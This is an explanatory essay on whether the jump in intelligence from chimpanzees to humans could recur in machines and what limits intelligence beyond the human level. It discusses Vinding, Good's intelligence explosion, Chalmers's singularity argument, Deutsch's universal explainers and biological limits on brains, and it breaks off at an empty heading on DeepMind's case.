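# Can jumps in intelligence be repeated, and what limits intelligence beyond the human level?

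## What it means for a gain in intelligence to be discrete, repeatable or capped

Human brains are roughly three times the size of chimpanzee brains. Both species use tools and learn from their companions, but only humans have science. This contrast between a moderate difference in brains and an enormous difference in what the two species do raises the questions of whether a jump in intelligence can happen again and how far intelligence can go beyond the human level. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that another such jump, this time in a machine, could produce something as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that this comparison is misleading because the human gain was of a kind that happens only once. The two sides often mean different things by "jump", so the terms need to be defined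 first.

### Discrete gains and what people mistake for them

A discrete gain is a large increase in what a mind or system can do, caused by one identifiable change. For example, a person who could not read because of cataracts can read within days of an operation. Ten years of piano lessons may change a person as much, but that gain is not discrete, because no single lesson caused it.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a closely related idea, the discontinuity. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.) A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above the level people expected from the earlier trend. The group measures its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced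 the same gain. Chess programs made such a jump in 2007, equal to a little over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events each equal to more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. Years of progress are a convenient unit, but someone has to judge how the old trend would have continued, and a break in a curve is not enough to identify its cause.

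AI Impacts also excludes jumps that occur when a measure first rises above zero. When the first scooter of a given brand is made, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which in this unit is infinitely many years of progress in a day. That jump is unimportant, but the human case looks uncomfortably similar, since the amount of science on Earth also went from none to some. Much of the dispute is about whether that was a jump along an existing curve or the start of a new one.

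A rise that is fast but smooth can be mistaken for a discrete gain. Savings that earn 7 percent a year double about every ten years and grow nearly thirtyfold in fifty, though the growth rate never changes. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, observes in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that growth over thousands of years looks continuous from afar but like a series of separate inventions close up. AI Impacts argues that when AI improves AI, each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, even if bystanders could hardly tell the difference.

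Another is a threshold, a point at which a small change in a cause produces a large change in the result. A puddle that cools from ten degrees to one looks the same throughout, but two more degrees of the same cooling turn it to ice. Aeroplanes crossed a threshold in 1919. They had been gaining speed and range for years, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly it nonstop, and then the record speed rose about fourfold at once. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) speculated that minds have a threshold as well. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, he wrote, but a small percentage on top of that would buy "the baby Newton and better". If he was right, the extra spending would have a large effect because the machine was already near the threshold, and spending the same small percentage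 again might add very little.

The last kind of false jump is a change that exists only in the measure. A pupil whose marks climb steadily from 30 to 51 goes from failing to passing an exam with a pass mark of 50, though the marks themselves never jump. This is a serious problem for intelligence, which has no agreed unit. The philosopher David Chalmers defends the idea that machine intelligence could grow explosively, but he concedes in *The Singularity* (2010) that for almost any measure on which the argument works, someone can construct a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitive sense of who or what is more intelligent. That seems fair, but it means that "a gain as large as the human one" has no exact meaning until somebody specifies the scale.

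### What a repeat requires

A gain is repeatable if the same kind of cause can act again from the new level and produce a gain of similar size. Many gains that are not repeatable in this sense still continue to grow.

Writing moved memory out of people's heads and onto clay, where it could outlast them. Libraries, paper and hard disks have since enlarged that outside memory enormously, but a species can acquire its first outside memory only once. The wheel replaced dragging with rolling. Bearings and tyres cut friction further, but the wheel had already removed so much that no later improvement can save as much again. The printing press is harder to classify. It cut the labour of copying a book from months to a small fraction of that, and digital copying later cut it by another huge factor. The gain was repeated as a ratio, but the second cut saved far less labour per copy because there was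 far less left to save.

Vinding bases his case on steps like the first of these, which he calls "zero-to-one" differences. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one that can express physics, and from harvesting no energy beyond what they digested to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. He argues that people can add to either but can't repeat the step from zero.

A proof that the human gain in intelligence cannot recur would not rule out an equally large gain from a different change. The invention of the wheel could not be repeated, but transport still made later leaps through other inventions, such as the steam engine and the aeroplane. Whether a gain counts as repeatable also depends on how broadly one describes its cause. Writing is unique by definition if it is described as "the first external memory", but printing and the internet look like repeats if it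 is described as "an easier way to pass on knowledge". A broad description is useful only if it helps to predict how large the next gain will be, and loose analogies between apes, humans and machines tend to fail at this.

Chalmers similarly distinguishes ways of making a mind by whether they are "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, and neither does brain emulation, the close simulation of a particular brain on a computer. The first working emulation would be a large gain, but Chalmers points out that once the copy behaves like the original, better copying does not make it more intelligent. He expects machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train the system for longer.

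### Good's argument from 1965

The best-known claim that gains in intelligence can repeat comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". In the abstract, he expects ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but declines to guess what principles they will use.

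Good's passage includes all three requirements for a repeat. The cause (a mind designing a mind) stays the same, it acts each time from the new level, and its effect is comparable each time. Good did not defend the third requirement in that passage. Chalmers isolates it as the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

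If every generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the twenty-fifth is more than ten times as intelligent as the starting point, and there is no upper limit. Chalmers considers the objection that the gains might instead shrink from 10 percent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on. Each machine would still design a better one, but the series would never get beyond about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this type. He nevertheless finds it plausible that gains will stay proportional, because among humans a modest advantage in design ability, such as Turing's over the average person, seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example is weakened by the fact that Turing also had a great deal of other people's mathematics to work with. AI Impacts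 is more skeptical of the whole idea, because positive feedback loops are common and very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate anything.

### Smarter, faster or more numerous

Two definitions of intelligence are enough here. The first is performance across many tasks. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter summarized some 70 definitions in this way, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The second is efficiency at acquiring new skills. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, prefers this definition because enough training data can make a system skilled at almost any given task. A system can improve a lot on one measure and little on the other.

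Superintelligence, in the sense of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, an entry in an online forum's reference pages.
- A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system; the EA Forum takes this wording from the book too.
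- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in the phrase of the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

Only the third needs a better individual thinker. A gain in speed needs only the same mind on faster hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, reports that electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons, which gives some idea of how much speed could increase. A mind built from them would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since that also depends on how many steps each thought takes. A collective improves when it gains members or organises them better, even if no member becomes more intelligent.

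The routes suit different work. According to the same summary, someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but share an "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. Chalmers, by contrast, does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence.

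Vinding attributes the human gain over chimpanzees largely to networks of brains that exchange and store knowledge. On this view, much of the gain was collective, so a single cleverer machine would not repeat it, though a million cooperating copies of an ordinary machine might come closer.

### Four kinds of ceiling

A ceiling is a level of performance that nothing can exceed on a given task, or with given information or resources. Headroom is the distance between the best human performance on a task and its ceiling. The question "Is there a limit to intelligence?" is too vague to answer, but there are four kinds of possible limit, and raising each would take something different.

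Some tasks limit how well anyone can perform, and extra intelligence can't raise that limit; only a harder task leaves more room for improvement. The best anyone can do at noughts and crosses is never lose, and many children manage that. Chess leaves people more room to improve. Vinding gives the highest human rating as 2882 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from rating differences, and cites estimates of around 3600 for the best possible player. Against that player, the human would score one or two points in a hundred games. The 3600 figure is an estimate because nobody has solved chess.

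Other limits come from the information available. No mind can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run if it knows only that the coin is fair. Greater intelligence would not improve its predictions without more information. Better instruments could provide that by measuring the coin's spin as it leaves the hand.

Computation and physics also set limits. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines that design processors double their own speed after two years, then after one, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But energy is finite and signals cannot travel faster than light. Chalmers accepts that the doublings must stop, though he doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the limit. Communication has already reached such a limit. A commenter on *two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* remarks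 that messages around the Earth reached the speed of light many decades ago, and that this large step "cannot be repeated". The amount of data that people send has still kept growing.

Finally, progress can become too expensive long before it becomes impossible. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports a 2022 finding by Thompson and colleagues that exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. If each doubling of computing power produces one equal step, ten steps require about a thousand times the original computing power and twenty require about a million times. Whether that counts as slow progress again depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so linear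 gains in Elo are exponential gains in odds. A cost ceiling is also the least firm of the four limits, because a cheaper method or a richer sponsor can move it.

Writers fall into three broad camps. Some hold that the human gain was a step from nothing to something, which later minds can extend but not repeat. Others hold that gains as large as the human one remain possible, since humans may be the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (Nick Bostrom, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom's*). Still others expect a bounded superintelligence, an AI well above the best humans at most tasks that stops at a finite level, with no runaway growth.

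## The view that the human gain could happen only once

Writers in the first camp mostly accept that machines will outperform people at many tasks, but they deny that any machine could be to people what people are to chimpanzees. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made one of the best-known versions of that comparison. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years, a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". In an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he added that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between chimpanzees and humans.

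### Steps from zero to one

Vinding accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at a wide range of mental tasks, though chimpanzees have better working memory and apparently win some maze video games. He takes three differences between individual humans and chimpanzees from research on human uniqueness: humans can learn language, they are strongly inclined to learn from others, and they cooperate closely within their own group. These differences matter to his argument because they led to symbolic language and cumulative technology. Other animals use sticks and stones, and some even shape them, but only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors.

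His next premise is that both of these were steps from zero. People once had no conceptual physics, but astronomers now predict the movements of the planets so accurately that later minds can only reduce the remaining error. Biologists, who once didn't know that species evolve by natural selection, have now worked out the main history of life on Earth, which "can only be done once".

Vinding then makes a historical claim, that the leap did not happen when the human brain appeared. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as people do now, but nobody around them could teach it. The leap came later and took thousands of years. Language made technology easier to improve, and technology such as books and telescopes improved knowledge in turn. Vinding concludes that a better "brain" in a single machine would not produce a comparable leap on its own, and that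 one AI is unlikely to race suddenly ahead of the rest of the world. (The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Quintin Pope also question what the human case can teach about AI, on other grounds.)

The historical claim is more secure. Archaeologists disagree about when knowledge began to accumulate, but a child who grew up today without teachers or books would not work out physics, however good its brain. The premise about zero is weaker, because people still take first steps within established sciences. When Darwin published his theory in 1859, nobody knew what carries heredity. About a century later, biologists had found the structure of DNA and begun to read its code, which was also a step from nothing. Vinding could reply that genetics only extended an understanding of life that people already had, but then he needs a way other than intuition to tell an extension from a first step.

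### A threshold that a community crosses once

A small model makes the argument more exact. Let K be a community's stock of knowledge, counted in items. Each generation discovers one item from scratch. It also forgets some of what its parents knew and derives new items from what they left. If it loses 5 of every 100 old items and derives 10 new ones, it ends up with 105, so old knowledge grows by a factor r of 1.05. The stock in the next generation is then

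K(next) = rK + 1.

When r is below 1, the stock stops growing once losses cancel discoveries, which happens when K = rK + 1, or K = 1/(1 − r). When r is 1 or more, the stock keeps growing forever. The results for a community that starts with nothing are as follows.

| r | Stock after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | levels off at 10 |
| 0.99 | 63 | levels off at 100 |
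| 1.00 | 100 | grows without limit |
| 1.05 | about 2,600 | grows without limit |
| 1.10 | about 138,000 | grows without limit |

Crossing r = 1 makes a difference in kind. A community at 0.99 never gets past 100 items, while one at 1.01 eventually passes any number. The difference takes a long time to show, though. After 100 generations the two have about 63 and 170 items, and after 1,000 they have 100 and about two million. This fits Vinding's claim that people had the necessary brains long before they achieved much with them. It also fits his claim that the step can't recur, because a community that stays above the threshold cannot cross it again.

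But the model also gives his opponents some support. Raising r from 0.99 to 1.05 makes the stock after 100 generations about 41 times as large. Raising it again from 1.05 to 1.10 makes the stock about 53 times as large, so the second change would look like the bigger leap to someone who saw only the results, even though it is a smaller change in r and crosses no threshold.

Supporters of Vinding's view can reply that the slower community eventually reaches the same amount of knowledge. At r = 1.05 it reaches 138,000 items after about 181 generations, compared with 100 for the faster one, whereas a community at r = 0.99 never does. With 25 years to a generation, the delay is about two thousand years. That may not be a difference in kind, but few people would describe a society two thousand years ahead of theirs as only slightly better informed. The exact figures are unreliable because the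 model keeps r constant, and discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out.

### Other first steps

Even if each step from zero can happen only once, other abilities might still be at zero, and copying a trained mind is one candidate. No animal has ever passed on everything it knew to its offspring. When a mathematician dies, her students keep only what she managed to teach them and what she wrote down. Engineers can copy a trained AI system exactly, so the copy starts with everything the original learned, including skills that nobody can put into words. In the model, exact copying would remove the loss of 5 items in every 100 and keep the gain of 10, which would raise r from 1.05 to 1.10.

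Merging memories is another candidate. Two people who have each spent ten years on a different science can pool their knowledge only by talking, writing and working together, and they never manage to share most of it. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the debate among Finney and colleagues, thought that direct links between minds would change less than people expect. He argued that firms and markets already join people into something superhuman, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and a chief executive's decisions rest on more prior work than one mind could do. He expected direct links to transform individual lives and perhaps make the larger process much more efficient, but he thought it would remain the same type of process.

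Sullivan's point counts against the claim that merged minds would be the first collective intelligence, but it does not show that the gain would be small. In the model, a modest rise in efficiency is a modest rise in r, which was enough to multiply the stock fifty-fold.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), Miles gives a separate reason, from evolutionary biology, for thinking that the human gain was final. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who identified eight major transitions in how living things store information and pass it from one generation to the next. These include the move from RNA to DNA, sexual reproduction and, last, language. Miles argues that language let people form groups of many thousands, held together by culture instead of kinship. In his view, natural selection then had nothing left to act on, so it could not make people any smarter. He expects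 the same limit for any intelligent species in the universe.

The step about selection is doubtful. Human genes kept changing after culture began. For example, genes that let adults digest milk spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. Even if Miles is right, his limit applies to minds that evolve and leaves open what engineers can build. He does not rule out advanced AI, but worries that it might lack compassion.

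Maynard Smith's list fits poorly with the view that Miles wants to support. It contains eight transitions, and even if each could happen only once, others still followed. Exact copying of trained minds would also change how information passes between generations, so it seems a reasonable candidate for a ninth.

### Whether people could understand a greater mind

Vinge made the comparison with chimpanzees, or with goldfish, partly because he believed that people would be unable to understand superhuman minds at all. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, replies that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, and that the size of the gap matters little. On his account, one mind can grasp the general nature of another if it can think abstractly and knows enough about minds. People can think abstractly, and computer science, neuroscience and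 the study of animal behaviour supply a good deal of the knowledge they need.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) concedes that people are slow and have limited, unreliable memories, but it seems to him that "given enough of us and enough time" they can understand just about anything important. Nobody has proved this intuition, and Hanson admits that the apparent generality of human language and computation has "seduced" him.

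Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, makes the same argument with an extreme example, which Vinding also quotes. A Matrioshka brain is an imaginary computer that surrounds a star and runs on its energy. Physicists can already calculate how much computing it could do in the star's lifetime, and they know that signals between several such brains could travel no faster than light. Game theory and evolutionary theory suggest that different patterns of information inside it would compete, because even its resources are finite. Naam thinks the real break in history came when humans evolved complex symbolic reasoning. He argues that *Homo sapiens* before that point could not have understood modern life, whereas people today can say something sensible about the world ten million years from now.

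Vinge conceded much in his reply. He had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and though he kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but would sit on top of an enormous amount of unconscious processing. Such a creature would seem quite human, apart from its extraordinarily good intuition. Hanson also made a concession in *Singularity*, another message from the debate, where he found it hard to object to Vinge's milder claim that future progress would be "qualitatively less understandable".

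The two men had nearly agreed about understanding, but neither had settled how capable such a mind might be. Vinge's creature is easy to imagine but might be impossible to compete with, just as a programmer can know exactly how a chess program chooses its moves and still lose every game to it.

General understanding can also be very limited. Hal Finney, a computer scientist in the same debate, pointed out that even a butterfly has a sort of working model of people as large animals to avoid. The model is correct but incomplete, and it helps the butterfly survive. Naam knows much more about the Matrioshka brain than the butterfly knows about people, but that knowledge still leaves out most of what matters. Similarly, anyone can learn that a human brain runs on about twenty watts, but knowing this doesn't help them predict what its owner will invent.

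Hanson's side has a good answer to the comparison with insects. Unlike a butterfly, which can't study or understand explanations, people can ask questions, run experiments and invent new concepts, so they could improve a poor understanding of a greater mind. How far they would get depends on how much there is to learn and how quickly that mind changes.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a stronger conclusion from a different argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that has an explanation. If so, no mind could understand a kind of thing that people can't.

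The argument starts from computers. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that a single machine with a few simple operations can carry out any computation that any other machine of its general type can, given enough time and memory. A cheap laptop with enough storage could therefore imitate a supercomputer, only far more slowly. A machine either has this universality or lacks it, and once a machine has it, better engineering can make it faster but can't expand what it can compute.

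Deutsch finds similar jumps elsewhere, such as in numeral systems. Roman numerals need new symbols or ever longer strings as numbers grow, but the ten digits, with places for units, tens, hundreds and so on, can represent any whole number. Such a system can't be improved in that respect.

He applied this to brains on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that each part of a brain affects the others through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the same signals and adjusted the same chemicals could therefore replace that part, and nobody could tell the difference. Suitable additions could give a person any ability that a machine has, so humans and AGIs "have the same range". In a talk, *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Deutsch concluded that AGIs are people. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people already extend their speed and memory with paper and computers.

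The argument so far relies on well-tested ideas. Mathematicians have proposed many general models of computation since the 1930s, and the realistic ones all compute the same things as Turing's. Most scientists also expect that a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, although nobody has done this for a human brain.

But Turing universality is about running a program that someone supplies, and explanation requires a mind to come up with something new. A home computer from 1980 was universal, apart from its finite memory, yet it produced no explanations. Deutsch accepts this. He holds that explaining takes a special kind of program, which nobody has yet written, and that progress in ordinary AI is not progress toward it. So his claim that human brains run such a program, and that there is nothing it cannot explain, needs support from outside the theory of computation. His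 main defence is that people could not tell a world with parts they can never explain from a world that runs on magic. That is a good reason to keep looking for explanations, but a weaker reason to think that people will always find them.

A person can also follow a computation without understanding it. A patient ten-year-old with a pencil could carry out every step of a program that proves a difficult theorem and still have no idea what the proof meant.

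Another problem with the idea that nothing lies beyond universality is that a system can be universal for one set of things and still leave others out. The ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but the whole numbers do not include a half or the square root of two, so mathematicians had to extend the system. There is good evidence that no realistic computation lies outside Turing's set, but nobody has defined the equivalent set for explanation precisely enough to check.

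### What "given enough time" leaves out

*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a blog post, raises the practical objection that not all universal computers are equally capable, because real machines have finite memory and speed. Deutsch would agree and say that these are differences of degree. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on whether human memory and speed are really so easy to extend.

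Differences of degree can be very large. The fastest supercomputers do more than a billion billion arithmetic steps a second. A person doing one step a second, without sleep, would need over thirty billion years to match one second of that work, more than twice the age of the universe. Hanson's "enough of us" helps a lot, but not enough. Even if all eight billion people shared the work perfectly, they would need about four years to match that second, and many calculations don't divide so neatly.

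Deutsch's obvious reply is that people would use the supercomputer. This is often right, because a very long search can end in a short explanation, such as a formula that fits on one page, which people can understand without doing the search. If the result has no short explanation, people can check the answer only by trusting another machine. Chess players and mathematicians have begun to test which of these happens. Even a complete explanation may be worthless in a contest with a faster mind if it arrives four years late.

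If Deutsch is right, people could in principle come to understand any fact, whereas chimpanzees presumably could never understand calculus. But who makes the discoveries, wins the contests or runs the economy still depends on speed and cost.

### The step that nobody can name

A chimpanzee could not have named language as the thing it lacked, because naming things requires language. People might be equally unable to identify a comparable ability that they lack, so the fact that nobody can think of a good candidate is only weak evidence that no such ability exists.

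The usual reply is that a chimpanzee can't name anything, whereas people often describe abilities they lack. Turing described the universal computer in 1936, years before anyone built one, so people have foreseen at least one jump of the kind Deutsch means. Hanson makes a related complaint about the idea of an incomprehensible mind. That idea implies that the sciences of mind have missed all the most important concepts, and nobody can examine this claim unless its proponents name one of those concepts.

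Still, abstract thought has not always been enough to foresee the next step. People had language for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and there is no sign that anyone foresaw it, though they left no records that could show otherwise. Someone who wondered then what might come after speech would probably have imagined better speech rather than writing.

Discovering an ability of a new kind would be more of a problem for Deutsch than for Vinding. Deutsch holds that nothing lies beyond universal explanation, so a single such ability would refute him. Vinding's warning against the chimpanzee comparison could still hold, because the new step need not be as large as the last one, and it might again take a whole culture many generations to use it.

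## The view that further large gains are possible

Writers who expect further gains as large as the human one can accept that a species crosses some thresholds only once. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that every improvement is one-time in a sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet people keep inventing things. He is willing to believe that humans crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over it, and he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds lie in the past.

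### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the evolution of hominids, the upright apes that gave rise to humans. Natural selection keeps mutations that happen to help, and it worked in much the same way throughout the last few million years. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the one before, improvements should have come ever more slowly. By his dates, the lineage took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, whose brain was not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers, since nobody knows how much cleverer each was than the last. He replies that tools, campfires and skull sizes also seem to him to show steady or slightly accelerating progress, though he calls this reply hand-waving.

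Yudkowsky draws a firmer conclusion from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with slightly less. If extra thinking no longer helped survival, selection would keep the energy saving and brains would shrink. Hominid brains instead grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, even though the extra tissue needed extra food. Yudkowsky infers that larger brains were still producing better thinking, and that the benefit to survival still outweighed the need for more food. The growth was also modest, far short of a hundredfold, which counts against models in which every small step up in intelligence requires a multiple of the previous hardware.

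Hominid brains could have improved steadily even as further improvements became harder, because selection may have intensified as survival came to depend more on intelligence. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, it has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. Among 500,000 individuals, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. An advantage a hundred times smaller has a 0.06 percent chance and needs about 87,500 generations, or over two million years at 25 years each, which is longer than the whole period since *Homo erectus* in his dates. If the benefit of each mutation had fallen that far, brains would have almost stopped evolving.

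But this formula counts offspring, not intelligence. A hominid barely cleverer than its rivals may have gained a large reproductive advantage, just as a sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second takes the whole prize. Selection could then have stayed strong while the gains in ability shrank. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, in which everyone competes for the mate who seems even slightly smarter. He also concedes that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in very recent evolution, and that Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than modern people.

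The fossils are decent evidence that returns held up on the way to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens beyond it. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for difficulty to rise sharply just after that level. That seems right, though difficulty could still rise gradually.

### Barely clever enough

Nick Bostrom has remarked that humans may be the stupidest species able to start a technological civilisation. The idea depends on timing, because evolution changes brains slowly while a civilisation can arise quickly once a species is able to build one. The first species to reach the minimum intelligence should therefore start one before evolution has carried it far beyond that minimum. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane was poor for a similar reason. They flew as soon as they had a machine that could get off the ground, and its performance was no guide to the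 limits of flight.

The dates fit fairly well. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. If ability rose at a constant rate over the six million years, only the last 5 percent of the increase happened after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

It is less clear when the lineage passed the minimum. Farming arose separately in several regions after the last ice age ended, so climate may have held people back. Vinding's account suggests that the slow accumulation of knowledge may also have delayed them. Hominids may already have been clever enough a million years ago. Modern people would then be a sixth of the climb above the minimum instead of a twentieth, which is still fairly close.

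A bigger problem is that humans could be near the minimum and still be close to the maximum. To show that large gains are possible, supporters need evidence that human brains are far from the best possible design, or that something particular to biology kept them from improving further. Yudkowsky argues for the first by pointing out that people play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and that most can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

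### What holds brains back

Biology could limit intelligence in many ways. According to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the brain makes up 2 percent of an adult's weight but burns 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest, and in newborns the share is 65 percent. Communication accounts for about 80 percent of the human cortex's energy use. As brains grow, signals have further to travel along axons, the fibres that connect nerve cells. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and increases signal speed by only about 40 percent. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the energy.

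Shrinking the parts does not help much either. Nerve cells produce their signals with protein valves that sometimes open by accident. A thick axon has so many valves that a few accidental openings make little difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, and he thinks those in the cortex are already close to that limit.

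Birth is another constraint, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but not why heads stopped growing where they did, since many people with larger than average heads are born safely. Nerve cells are also slow, firing at most about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can contain only about a hundred steps that depend on one another, however many cells work side by side. Yudkowsky estimates that people talking nonstop for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, would make about a trillion remarks. A computer processor from 2013 performed a hundred times that many steps in a day, though each step was far simpler than a remark.

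Differences between people suggest that even the human brain's current design has room for improvement. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was apparently not twice the normal size, but he produced far more than twice as much science as the average person. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with IQ, so it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in IQ, and childhood nutrition may explain some of that. Scientific output exaggerates differences in ability, because a slightly quicker mathematician can get all the credit for a theorem. Von Neumann also had excellent teachers. Even so, it would be odd if the limit of a design that varies this much were just above the average.

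The same biology also supports an argument against further large gains. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist who studies how brains encode information, told Scientific American that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Laughlin agrees, and doubts that there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist, adds that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look nothing alike but use the same basic circuits for vision, smell and navigation. These separate lineages may have settled on the same circuits because little room for improvement remains.

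Most of these limits don't apply to machines. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains, and its size isn't limited by a skull or a mother's body. Engineers can also discard a design and start again, which evolution can't do. Yudkowsky gives the example of the wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times, mostly because the intermediate stages are useless to an animal. Similarly, Roth's shared circuits might be the best design evolution can reach starting from nerve cells, but not the best possible design for thinking.

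But machines have a wiring problem too, similar to the elephant's. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI* that as AI models grow, computers can spend most of their time moving data between chips and memory instead of computing, which also brings diminishing returns. Biology explains why brains might have stopped at the human level and gives no reason to expect machines to stop there, but it doesn't show how much further machines can go.

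### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers tries to reach far superhuman AI without relying on any particular technology. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI at the human level.
- If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- If there is AI of that kind, there will be AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

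He allows centuries for the first of these developments and decades for each of the others. Each is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones, such as a war or a ban.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first, as summarised by his critic Prinz (2013), is that the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. This premise is probably the easiest to accept, at least for anyone who agrees that thinking is a physical process.

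The second premise depends on people reaching human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can keep improving. LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* gives ordinary programming as a possible example, since all known software seems improvable. But some software can't get any better at its task. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly can be made faster or shorter, but it can't play any better. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether general intelligence resembles noughts and crosses or chess in this respect. A method might also be extendible only up to a point. For example, a method that works by imitating people might stop improving once there are no better people to imitate.

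Chalmers supports the third premise with the proportionality thesis. His conclusion concerns a finite level of intelligence, so strictly he needs gains to stay proportional only until machines reach that level. If a series of machines begins with a 10 percent gain and each later gain is nine tenths of the one before, the series levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level. Whether that would be a modest lead or an overwhelming one depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

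He lists the obstacles himself, and some are structural. There may be no minds much more intelligent than humans, or such minds may be possible but people are not quite clever enough to design one. Each gain in intelligence may also lead to a smaller one. Another obstacle is that growth in one ability might not bring growth in others, so machines could become better and better at designing AI but stay mediocre at medicine or politics.

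The remaining obstacles could prevent more capable machines from being built even if the ability to build them existed. People might decide against it, or the machines might not want to build successors. Disasters and shortages could also prevent it, and Prinz's main objection is that human life may end long before any such machine exists. Chalmers expects the main obstacles to be a lack of motivation rather than a lack of capacity. If he is right, the absence of far superhuman AI in a few centuries would not show that it was impossible.

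### Google DeepMind's case against a human-level plateau

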